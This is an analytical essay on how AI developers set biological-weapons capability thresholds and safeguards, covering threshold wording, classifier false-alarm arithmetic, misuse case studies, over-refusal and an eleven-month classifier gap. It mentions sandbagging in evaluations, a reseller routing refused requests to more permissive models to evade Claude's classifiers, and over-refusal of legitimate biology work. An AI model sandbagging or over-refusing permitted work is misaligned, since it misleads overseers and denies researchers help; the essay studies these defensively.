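Developers revise these policies often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has gone through nine versions, five of them in 2026, and the most recent appears to be version 3.4, in effect since 8 July. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) described it in May as still the foundation of its approach. In August, however, Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after its agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, so the wording below may change.

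Both companies have a lower threshold for known weapons and a higher one for new ones. Anthropic calls its two CB-1 and CB-2.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What for | How much help | What the developer then does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Making or obtaining a weapon with serious potential for catastrophe, and using it | "Significant" help | Keeps its "ASL-3" protections or better ones |
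| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Designing and using a new weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19 | Enough to replace a world-leading specialist | Extends protections of that strength to more uses, and advises policymakers |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | "Meaningful" help beyond the tools of 2021 | Tightens security, and adds safeguards against misuse before outside release |
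| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or no one if the model can do the work itself | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or making a regulated or new one | Enough to make it possible | Halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) combines access controls, continual testing, protection against model theft, and filters on user prompts and model responses.

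The "novice" in OpenAI's and Anthropic's lower thresholds has some scientific training, and so belongs to the middle group that the U.S. AI Safety Institute's illustrative profiles omit. OpenAI's threshold requires only that a model help the novice create a threat, while Anthropic's also requires help with using it. A model that helped with production but not with release could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

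Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic quantifies how much help a model must provide to meet its threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the AI Lab Watch newsletter, objects that OpenAI's High threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. If ten million people had the necessary background, that could mean anywhere from a thousand people to all ten million. The word "significantly" in Anthropic's threshold is just as vague.

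CB-2 is more exact. Anthropic gives the example of a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, and says the specialists it would otherwise have to recruit perhaps number in the hundreds. It also uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline, much as OpenAI uses 2021. A fixed baseline prevents a series of small increases from seeming harmless because each is compared only with the one before.

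Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, defines a "critical capability level" as the minimum capability a model would need to cause severe harm by one of the main foreseeable routes. For CBRN, those routes involve helping someone develop, prepare or carry out an attack. In April 2026 the company added "tracked" levels below the critical ones, for risks that are significant but not severe. When deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, the company considers, among other things, what other public models can already do. Its baseline can therefore move as those models change, unlike baselines tied to fixed dates.

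The Chinese framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, defines red lines as unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines as concrete scenarios that could lead to them. Developers must strengthen safeguards and control the release of a model in the yellow zone, and must suspend development, deployment or both for a model in the red zone. When the laboratory tested 18 models in mid-2025, it placed none in the red zone. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports that the laboratory could not rule out the yellow zone for most of them in biology and chemistry.

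### Four premises

The case for deciding by capability threshold rests on four premises:

1. A model acquires a dangerous ability before anyone does harm with it.
2. Tests reveal the ability in time.
3. Adequate safeguards exist for a model with that ability.
4. The developer will apply them even if they cost money or delay a release.

If any one of them fails, a developer can have a well-drafted threshold and still release a dangerous model.

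### Ability before harm

Capability thresholds suit biology better than most fields because turning a model's advice into physical material takes weeks or months. A developer that tests its model before release should therefore have a head start on an attacker.

A model's useful ability can grow after its release as people find better prompts and connect it to scientific software, and as the developer ships improved versions. To account for this, Google DeepMind tests models with extra tools and computing power and sets "alert thresholds" below the critical level. These are meant to warn the company that a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or move the alert thresholds.

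Setting such a margin requires predicting how fast models will improve, and the Forecasting Research Institute's first panel badly underestimated that pace for virology questions. Anthropic required its tests to leave a fixed margin for growth in computing power until October 2024. It dropped the requirement because the science of evaluation was too immature for anyone to predict confidently how large the margin should be. The premise is plausible for biology, but nobody knows how long the head start is.

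### What tests can settle

Anthropic's review contains the best objection to the second premise. The company's models now pass most of the biological tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". It supported the laboratory trial with novices hoping for better evidence, but found the results ambiguous and already out of date when they arrived.

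A model might also perform below its real ability in a test, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI addresses this by finding test methods that overcome sandbagging or by assuming a cautious upper limit for the model's ability.

Developers have dealt with the ambiguity by applying the safeguards unless they can show that the model is below the threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI have both done this without having established that their models had crossed it. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became Anthropic's first model with ASL-3 protections. Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user, as High capability in biology.

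Claude Opus 4 was among the models in the novices' laboratory trial. The results suggest that it was below the CB-1 threshold for the average novice, but they are too uncertain to prove it. Anthropic's decision to apply the safeguards still looks right, because wrongly leaving them off could have led to an epidemic, while wrongly applying them would mean that some biologists had legitimate questions refused.

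This reasoning depends on safeguards that are ready and not too burdensome. The response at OpenAI's Critical threshold is to stop development, so a company that acts whenever it "cannot rule out" a capability could have to stop often. Precaution also has a political drawback, which Anthropic acknowledges. A company that says it is unsure whether its model is dangerous gives governments and competitors little reason to act.

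### Safeguards for the most capable models

At the lower thresholds, the third premise has held up fairly well. Anthropic reports that ASL-3 proved feasible at reasonable cost, but does not guarantee that the protections will withstand attackers who keep adapting.

The safeguards for higher capability thresholds are much less settled. OpenAI's framework does not specify what safeguards would be adequate for a Critical model. For CB-2, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry make models hard to misuse or steal even for well-resourced attackers, with security at roughly the fourth level of RAND's five-level scale. Its own plan promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied more widely. Anthropic is open about this gap, but it has not committed to the protection it considers necessary.

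Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the two developers that have said most about model theft, have moved in different directions on insider threats. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop. It argued that the danger at CB-1 comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a widely shared jailbreak is more likely than theft to cause this. Google DeepMind has since raised its security standard for misuse risks to cover insider threats and well-resourced non-state groups, according to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Anthropic's argument is sound for novices but weaker for CB-2, where one capable team with a stolen model could be enough to cause serious harm.

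*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies and found that none had set a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Anthropic argues that a fixed list of controls is too rigid for models that do not exist yet, and asks developers for "a strong argument" that the risk is contained. This allows for better safeguards later. But Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument. Under its policy, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is also an employee, make the final judgement on the company's own argument.

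### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic had an unusually direct answer to doubts about the fourth premise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. However, as Stelling and colleagues point out, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without them.

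Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the pledge. In its place, the company set out what it plans to do regardless of others and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. It gave three reasons:

- The zone of ambiguity made it hard to convince anyone else that a threshold had been crossed.
- Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and federal action on AI safety had made little progress.
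- One company might be unable to meet the requirements for more capable models. RAND describes the highest level on its security scale as currently impossible.

The collective action argument against pausing alone is that if a careful developer stops and careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research and influence policy. The public could end up less safe than if nobody had paused.

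The argument is strongest when competitors have equivalent models with weaker safeguards, and much weaker when the developer is ahead. Anthropic accepts this, and version 3.4 still commits it to delaying development if it has a significant lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic also promises to match its competitors' safety measures or wait if every competitor with a comparable model has strong ones.

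For biosecurity, though, these commitments have a serious gap. Both apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their ability to automate AI research, so a model that crossed CB-2 but not that threshold would trigger neither. Anthropic added in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate. It says it would strongly consider doing so, but an outsider cannot check whether it has.

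Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. A critic can fairly reply that a pledge to make sacrifices matters most just before they are required, and that Anthropic withdrew its pledge at that point. Anthropic says it chose to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher levels, and that defining the safeguards for those levels so that compliance was easy would have undermined the policy's spirit. That reasoning would be more persuasive if the new policy had kept a firm commitment for biology alone, where the company had already found that it could implement safeguards by itself.

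The new policy adds some accountability. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explain whether the benefits of its models justify the remaining risk, and say so when it considers that risk significant in absolute terms. If it relies heavily on the argument that competitors are just as dangerous, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. These requirements do not prevent a release, but they make Anthropic's reasons for it easier to criticise.

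OpenAI has kept its rule to halt development at the Critical level, which was first tested in cybersecurity. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its next model, GPT-6 Astra. According to Reuters, OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet stricter controls. It began releasing the model less than four weeks later, with the most advanced cyber functions restricted. OpenAI did give something up, which supports the fourth premise. But a halt that lasts until the developer has specified adequate safeguards can be short, because the developer decides what is adequate.

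### The rewording of CB-2

Anthropic changed its higher biological threshold in May 2026, three months after version 3.0.

| | February 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert support | A well-resourced team |
| How much help | Significant help | Enough to replace a scarce, world-leading specialist from design to use |
| Possible harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

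The one reason Anthropic (2026) gave in its public log was that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern". The change lowered the scale of harm required, which brought more weapons within the threshold. But it also required the model to replace a specialist, which excluded models that help a capable team a great deal but still leave it needing one.

The rewording matters for the two 2026 models that Anthropic judged to be below CB-2, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5.5. In June, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Mythos 5, a report that accompanies a new model, that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced threat actors. The February wording required only significant help, so Mythos 5 seems to have met that part of the threshold. But that wording also required harm far beyond COVID-19, which Mythos 5 might not have met. The rewording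 therefore may not have changed the verdict, but Anthropic changed the threshold just before it had to apply it.

Revising a threshold as models approach it can be reasonable, because people understand the threat better by then. The May wording is clearer than the earlier version, and a threshold too vague to apply offers no protection. But a company under commercial pressure would also revise its thresholds at that point. Stelling and colleagues describe a more worrying case at xAI, whose draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the thresholds for cybersecurity, and the final framework, published in August, left out the capability thresholds.

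When developers revise a threshold, they could judge the next model under both the old and the new wording and publish both verdicts. If the verdicts agreed, the revision would arouse little suspicion.

### Industries that state a tolerable probability

Other dangerous industries often set numerical limits on risk. Aviation regulators expect manufacturers to show that a failure likely to destroy an airliner will occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed treating the risk of an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is estimated at more than one in 5,000 per year.

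AI developers state, at most, the severity of the harm they want to prevent. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and xAI sets its threshold for misuse at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Neither company gives the probability of such harm it would accept, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI would release a model with a one in 100 chance of causing severe harm, or would require the chance to be as low as one in a million.

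The Forecasting Research Institute's first survey asked experts for the annual risk of an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths. Even in the scenario with strong safeguards and synthesis screening, their median forecast was 0.1 percentage points above their forecast with no condition, or an extra one in 1,000 each year. That increase alone is five times the annual probability the British limit allows, for an event at least 2,000 times as deadly. The comparison is rough, because the British figure applies to a single industrial activity and the forecast to all AI worldwide, but it suggests that a tolerance borrowed from industry would be very hard to meet.

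Showing that a model met a numerical risk tolerance would be just as hard. An aircraft manufacturer can test components until they fail and draw on data from millions of flights. An AI company has no comparable data, so if it wanted to release a model, it could choose assumptions that put the model's estimated risk under the limit. This is a good reason not to base a release decision on the number alone, but publishing a tolerance would still be useful because outsiders could ask how the company derived a threshold from it and notice if the company later relaxed the tolerance.

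### Grading the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk management organisation, compared companies' policies with the practices of industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They graded the twelve developers that had published frameworks after promising to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted areas. One researcher made the first assessment for each area, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

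| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing and evaluating risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on each criterion, combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

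The last row describes a hypothetical company that matches the best of its peers on every point. It would score three times the median, so companies could make up much of their shortfall without new scientific advances. Analysing and evaluating risk is the exception, because even the best practices combined score only 39%.

Meta scored 41% on risk modelling, which means working out the steps from a model's capability to harm. xAI scored 31%, and the other ten companies scored between 4% and 29%. xAI earned its score partly by publishing a causal pathway for biological and chemical weapons, but no company had published probabilities or severities for such pathways. Scores for setting a risk tolerance were lower. Meta received 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others were below 10%. No company expressed its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity.

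*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, lists eight companies whose policies include conditions for halting development. Stelling and colleagues graded the strength of such commitments at twelve companies. None scored above 50%, and eight scored 25% or less.

Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, so a low score does not prove that a company manages risk badly. A company with careful internal practices but a short document would score poorly, and one that ignored its own impressive document would still score well. They also did not judge the quality of the commitments, so a developer could earn credit for a clear threshold that was far too high to catch a dangerous model. The grades are therefore of limited use for assessing biosecurity, where the level of a threshold matters more than its presence.

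Some grades are also out of date. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, and its 50% for commitments to halt would presumably be lower now that it has dropped its pledge to do so. SaferAI helped G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, write the framework that came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can check for favouritism.

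## Safeguards when the same knowledge serves medicine and weapons

An AI developer that cannot show its model is below a capability threshold has to decide what to withhold, and from whom. In biology it can rarely decide by subject, because a vaccine developer and an attacker may both want to know why one strain of a virus causes worse disease than another, and they may ask in the same words. Blocking the question to protect against the attacker also denies the vaccine developer an answer.

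### Three classes of capability

In its appendix on chemical and biological misuse, the U.S. AI Safety Institute divides capabilities into three classes by how much legitimate use they have, and gives examples of the access controls each class might warrant.

| Class | Examples | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed dual-use: many legitimate uses, some potential for misuse | Reviewing literature, forming hypotheses, planning experiments | Basic identity check and monitoring |
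| High-impact dual-use: significant legitimate uses, serious potential for harm | Troubleshooting laboratory work, running instruments and design software, helping to make or modify agents | Also a check of the user's institution, and closer monitoring |
| Predominantly harmful: very limited legitimate uses | Turning an agent into a weapon, getting round biosecurity controls | Highly restricted, with continuous monitoring |

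Few scientists would miss the predominantly harmful capabilities if models lacked them. The hard choices concern high-impact dual-use capabilities, where the Institute places four of its seven task categories. One example is help with a failed experiment, which many laboratories want from a model.

The classes describe tasks, mostly without regard to what the task is applied to. Planning an experiment counts as mixed dual-use whether the organism is baker's yeast or a virus that could start a pandemic. The Institute suggests that developers may do better to map each capability to a step on a route to harm. That would distinguish the two cases, but it requires detailed threat profiles, which many developers lack.

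### What each layer does and costs

Developers combine several safeguards because none is reliable alone. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) sorts them by function and notes which ones the Forum's members included in their safety frameworks at the time.

| Function | What the developer does | Use by Forum members in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
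| Capability limitation | Keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model, or removes it | Data filtering in some frameworks; removal after training still experimental |
| Behavioural alignment | Trains the model to refuse harmful requests | Refusal training in all |
| Detection and intervention | Checks requests and answers, and watches accounts over time | Automated checks in all; specially trained classifiers and account monitoring in some |
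| Access control | Limits who can use the model and for what | Staged release and country restrictions in some; identity checks still experimental |

The Forum's remaining category covers support for outside defences such as synthesis screening. The Forum left out measures to protect models and safeguards from attack, so its taxonomy does not cover the security of model parameters.

Before training, developers can use keyword lists or classifiers to filter out documents about topics such as weapons production. Users then can't extract that information from the model, because it never learned it. But much of the knowledge needed to modify a dangerous pathogen also helps with vaccines. The Frontier Model Forum warns that dangerous abilities can emerge from combinations of harmless material, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute adds that skill in one area of biology may carry over to agents that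 were not in the training data. Filtering also makes the knowledge unavailable to everyone, including trusted researchers. Removing knowledge after training, known as unlearning, is more selective, but people can sometimes recover the knowledge with modest effort.

Refusal training changes how a model responds but leaves its knowledge in place. Trainers show the model examples of declining a dangerous request, then reward the answers that people or other AI systems prefer. This safeguard takes little compute to run because it adds no separate check. But it is shallow, and clever prompts or further training can undo it. The Institute calls such safeguards "often brittle" and notes that few techniques exist for judging whether they are adequate under real conditions.

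Classifiers are separate models that read the user's questions and the main model's answers. In a plan from October 2024, Anthropic described classifiers that would score an answer while the model was still writing it, so that the system could stop partway. A developer who learns of a new attack can update a classifier without retraining the main model. Classifiers also require extra computing, add some delay, and block some questions from people who meant no harm.

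Account monitoring looks for patterns that a single conversation may not reveal, such as repeated probing of one sensitive topic. To limit the cost, Anthropic planned to have a small model scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a more capable one. This slower analysis happens after the user has received an answer, so it may only stop misuse that has already begun. Monitoring also requires the developer to keep records of conversations, which some customers pay to avoid.

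Blocking and monitoring can work against each other. The Frontier Model Forum points out that an outright refusal may prompt a malicious user to change approach and become harder to detect. But answering in order to keep monitoring the user is worse if the answer is dangerous, so the case for refusing is much stronger when a capability is predominantly harmful.

Anyone who steals a model's parameters can run it without the safeguards on the developer's servers. Anthropic's 2024 plan therefore required several people to approve access to the parameters, made that access temporary, and included fake copies to expose intruders. Such controls slow the company's own researchers. The U.S. AI Safety Institute considers the highest levels of this security unnecessary unless the threat profiles include sophisticated, well-resourced actors, because simpler restrictions keep out most others. A developer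 can follow that advice only while its model is of little use to such actors.

Layers of safeguards protect best when they fail for different reasons, so the number of layers alone is a poor measure of protection. If three layers each stop 90% of attempts and fail independently, one attempt in 1,000 gets past all of them, but one in ten does if whatever defeats one layer also defeats the other two.

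### One malicious conversation in a million

Suppose that one conversation in a million is malicious, and that a classifier catches 99% of malicious conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent ones. In a million conversations, it will almost certainly flag the malicious one, along with about 1,000 innocent ones. A flag therefore has only about a one in 1,000 chance of being right, despite the classifier's low error rates.

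Catching every malicious conversation instead of 99% of them would barely change the ratio of false alarms to true ones. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would greatly reduce that ratio, to about 100 to 1. But if a developer lowers the rate by making the classifier less sensitive, it will also miss more malicious conversations.

Human review of every flag quickly becomes impractical. A service with ten million conversations a day would produce about 10,000 flags, only ten of them correct. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take more than 100 full-time staff, each with enough knowledge of biology to tell a worrying protocol from a routine one. Almost all the conversations they read would be innocent, which would make the few real cases harder to notice.

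A second automated check can reduce the number of flagged conversations that people must review. If it forwards 95% of the malicious conversations and 1% of the innocent ones, reviewers see about ten false alarms for each true one, which a small team could handle. That assumes the second check makes different mistakes from the first, but both may flag an innocent question about what makes a virus more virulent. If the second check forwards 30% of the innocent conversations, reviewers still see more than 300 false alarms for each true one.

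The average false-alarm rate for a whole service also doesn't show who gets blocked. False alarms about biological weapons fall mostly on people who talk about biology. If 1% of conversations concern the life sciences and all the false alarms come from them, a rate of 0.1% for the whole service is 10% for those conversations.

Counting flags by account makes this worse. If each of a user's conversations has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of three or more false alarms in 100 conversations is about one in 6,500. For a biologist whose conversations each have a 10% chance of a false alarm, it is above 99%. Suspending accounts after three flags would suspend nearly every biologist who used the service regularly, and hardly anyone else. The developer needs information beyond the flags to tell one biologist from another.

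These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows the true share of malicious conversations. If the share is below one in a million, the ratio of false alarms is even higher.

The same ratio of innocent to malicious users is an argument against two experimental ideas in the Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy. One is to train a model on false but plausible instructions for dangerous procedures. The other is to secretly slow down flagged users or give them useless or wrong answers. If about 1,000 innocent people are flagged for every malicious one, wrong answers would mostly mislead students and scientists. Some of them might act on those answers in a laboratory and get hurt, whereas an open refusal would do them no physical harm.

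### Five cases from September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provides the best public evidence on how these judgements work in practice. It describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic said it knew of no other private company that had published such evidence. It did not claim that the scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries.

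| Work | Possible legitimate use | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| A grant application to enhance a virus, sent through a platform that resold access to AI models | Better vaccines and treatments | Blocked the requests |
| Planning experiments on how a dangerous animal virus adapts to mammals | Early warning of natural pandemic strains | Confined the researcher to weaker models |
| A grant application on how a family of viruses evades the immune system | Weakening the viruses | Let the work through |
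| A catalogue of venom molecules and software to optimise them | New painkillers and other drugs | Largely let the work through |
| Redesign of toxins on a computer for a national research programme | Mostly therapeutic, as described by the researcher | Largely let the work through |

In all five cases, users concealed that they were accessing the service from places where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic says it banned the accounts when it detected and investigated the cases. In the two cases about venoms and toxins, it banned the accounts for breaking its rules on supported regions, not its rules on weapons.

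The bans did not always last. After Anthropic acted against the reseller platform in May 2026, its operator regained access within days. The virus research continued, and Claude later helped edit the written results. The platform's developer also arranged for more permissive models to receive requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic cites this case as evidence that its classifiers robustly protect the areas they cover. That is fair for the blocked requests, but the project still got help from Claude and possibly from its competitors.

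The work on the animal virus is better evidence that the classifiers work. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, using only two older or smaller models because the classifiers on the stronger models blocked this kind of research. Anthropic judged the help limited and mainly clerical. Nobody outside the company can check that judgement, but it is consistent with the safeguards' purpose.

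In the immune-evasion case, a customer of another reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application, including the central hypothesis and experimental design, in about an hour. The classifiers allowed this because the proposal aimed to weaken the virus. The findings would be equally useful to someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen the same trait. Most of this help, like most of the help with the animal virus, was planning and writing, which the U.S. AI Safety Institute would put in its least restricted class.

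Anthropic's concerns often came from the context of a request. The application to enhance a virus appeared to come from civilian researchers, but the work was to take place at a military institute. The researcher redesigning toxins asked Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague. A classifier that processes one question at a time would be unlikely to detect either fact.

Context is weak evidence of intent too. Military institutes also do defensive research, and scientists can have ordinary reasons for being vague about unpublished work. Concealed access is even weaker evidence, because anyone in an unsupported country has to hide their location to use Claude for any purpose. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

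Even the user may not know the purpose of the work. Anthropic cites the Soviet bioweapons programme Biopreparat, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. If an AI developer had asked one of them about the aim of an experiment, an honest answer would have been falsely reassuring.

Publishing such cases also risks harming the people in them. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* quoted the statement that Anthropic did not assert any intent to harm, but its headline still mentioned biological weapons. It also reported that the cases "provide evidence of capability", a phrase Anthropic had used about laboratory-style evaluations of models. Withholding the scientists' names was right.

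### Over-refusal and vetted access

Biologists have good reason to complain of over-refusal, the blocking of legitimate requests, because almost everyone a classifier blocks is innocent. Over-refusal most affects those who study dangerous pathogens, including people developing vaccines against them. A laboratory cannot plan its work with a tool that may stop answering halfway through a project. Delays to medicine also lead to deaths, even though nobody can identify the patients.

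Over-refusal can also weaken security. The reseller platform's developer described the code that sent sensitive requests to other models as a remedy for over-refusal, and told Claude that the customers, who were academic researchers, were sensitive to its blocking. When a needless refusal leads a scientist to use a more permissive model, the developer of the stricter model can no longer see what the scientist asks.

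Developers have dealt with this overlap partly by keeping their classifiers narrow. Anthropic described its ASL-3 protections as "narrowly focused" on certain tasks related to weapons. The protections targeted novices and known weapons, so by design they did not block research on new toxins. A broader classifier would have blocked more of that research, but also much of the drug discovery that resembles it.

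That answer has become harder to rely on as models have improved. Because Anthropic can no longer rule out that its models would help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, it has restricted a wide range of dual-use biology questions on recent models, notably Claude Fable 5. However, it also loosened the biology safeguards on one public model in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

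Another safeguard is vetted access, in which the developer checks who a researcher is and then relaxes some restrictions. Anthropic's 2024 plan would have judged applicants on their trustworthiness and the benefits of their work. By September 2026, Anthropic had concluded that trusted-user programmes were the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities, because a classifier cannot reliably identify intent in technical dual-use work. It added that other companies had taken similar steps.

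Vetting eases the base-rate problem by removing known biologists from the general pool. If vetted researchers account for 80% of the life-science conversations in the earlier example and no longer face the general classifier, false alarms fall from 1,000 to 200 per million conversations. The developer can then have reviewers spend more time on each remaining flag, or make the classifier stricter for unvetted users.

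Verifying users also creates new problems. The Frontier Model Forum lists friction, loss of privacy, the use of stolen identities, and the exclusion of legitimate users who need to be anonymous. The checks would probably be easy for staff at a well-known university, but they would be much harder for a student, a small company, or a scientist in a country the developer does not serve, even though some of the worst outbreaks begin far from well-known universities.

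Checking credentials would not have settled the September cases, because an affiliation does not show what the work is for. The researcher working on the animal virus was in a credible institutional setting, and some of the others worked on state-supported programmes.

Biological research institutions could supply some of the missing information. Before granting access to high-impact capabilities, an AI developer could ask for evidence that a review committee at the researcher's institution had approved the project. The committee would know far more about the laboratory than the developer does. This check would still depend on the committee's independence, which is doubtful when a state wants the research done. It would also depend on national rules, which in the United States are awaiting replacement.

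On balance, vetted access is a better answer to over-refusal than narrow or broad classifiers, provided developers limit it to capabilities that need it. Requiring credentials for textbook biology would burden many people and withhold little from attackers.

### Arguing that the safeguards are enough

Before release, the developer has to decide whether the residual risk is acceptable. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends writing down how the safeguards will reduce the risk, using the same structure as the estimate of marginal risk. The developer would predict how well the safeguards will work against each type of actor and record how the prediction affected its decision.

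Anthropic's 2025 report on its ASL-3 deployment safeguards sets out the standard the safeguards have to meet, summarises the threats, and then describes the plan for countering them. The company also committed to keep checking whether its conclusions still held as attackers and defenders adapted.

Such an argument covers only the threats the developer has chosen. Anthropic acknowledged other threats but did not require strong assurance against them. It considered them less likely, though it admitted it was uncertain about this. Focusing effort this way is reasonable, but a critic who thinks one of those threats is the main danger can accept every test result and still reject the conclusion.

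A 2026 Risk Report from Anthropic also lists a bug bounty (payments to outsiders who find weaknesses), threat intelligence and rapid response among the safeguards for models with ASL-3 protections. These are meant to find and fix failures in the other safeguards. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes investigators who follow up leads from detection tools, partners and public sources, ban the accounts involved, and use what they learn to improve the safeguards.

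Tests of safeguards usually measure how many attempts they stop, which can differ greatly from how much risk they remove. Suppose 100 people seek a model's help with an attack. Ninety are novices who would each have a 0.1% chance of success with that help, and ten are skilled people who would each have a 2% chance. The expected number of successes is 0.09 from the novices and 0.2 from the skilled group. Safeguards that stopped only the novices, and all of them, would stop 90% of the users but remove 31% of the risk. Developers should therefore report results by type of actor, as the Institute suggests, and give most weight to the actors who are hardest to stop.

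Testing cannot determine how much residual risk is acceptable. Anthropic's Risk Reports use ratings such as "very low" and "low", without probabilities, so readers can see that a rating has changed but not how much the estimated risk has changed.

### Eleven months without classifiers

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, disclosed a failure that testing the classifiers would not have found, because they were not running. The Next Web reported that from May 2025 to April 2026 the classifiers did not cover traffic on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on the company's models. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written the day after the report was published, also describes an eleven-month gap that the company had not noticed earlier.

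A setting intended only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the records that would have sent suspicious traffic to reviewers. The two nominally separate layers therefore shared a single point of failure.

Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even the modestly skilled attackers that Anthropic's CB-1 threshold describes. According to The Next Web, Anthropic admitted that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors.

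After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, or about nine per million exchanges. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from exercises in which contractors sent harmful requests as a test. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen test transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with possible dual-use content but no clearly concerning misuse.

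This is fairly reassuring, but the search had weaknesses. Anthropic conceded that a job testing models with harmful requests would have given a malicious person that access. Such a person's conversations would have been among the 378 test transcripts, of which staff read 30. If around 30 of the 378 had been harmful, it would not be very surprising for a sample of 30 to include none of them. The search also depended on one model's ability to recognise dangerous biology, and nobody would have read a transcript that it failed to flag.

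The Next Web described a second failure on the same platforms. In April 2026 an outsider alerted Anthropic that a few contractors had obtained access to models beyond their assigned work. For about two weeks that access included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without biological classifiers to block its answers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and reported no theft of model parameters or customer data. The quick response deserves credit, but the access had been open for several weeks before an outsider brought it to the company's attention.

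Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the eleven-month gap had raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It still went back to its first Risk Report, from February, and raised the rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". The February assessment had not considered the feedback platforms. Anthropic also concluded that other undiscovered gaps of this kind were now more likely to exist.

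Anthropic deserves some credit for that correction, since it could have kept quiet about the gap, and The Next Web found no comparable disclosure from a rival. The correction also shows that an argument about safeguards can be wrong even when every statement about the safeguards themselves is true. The classifiers may have worked as well as the tests indicated wherever they were running, but the mistake was to assume that they were running everywhere. A developer can check that assumption by sending harmless trial requests through every route into the model, which is easier than testing a classifier.

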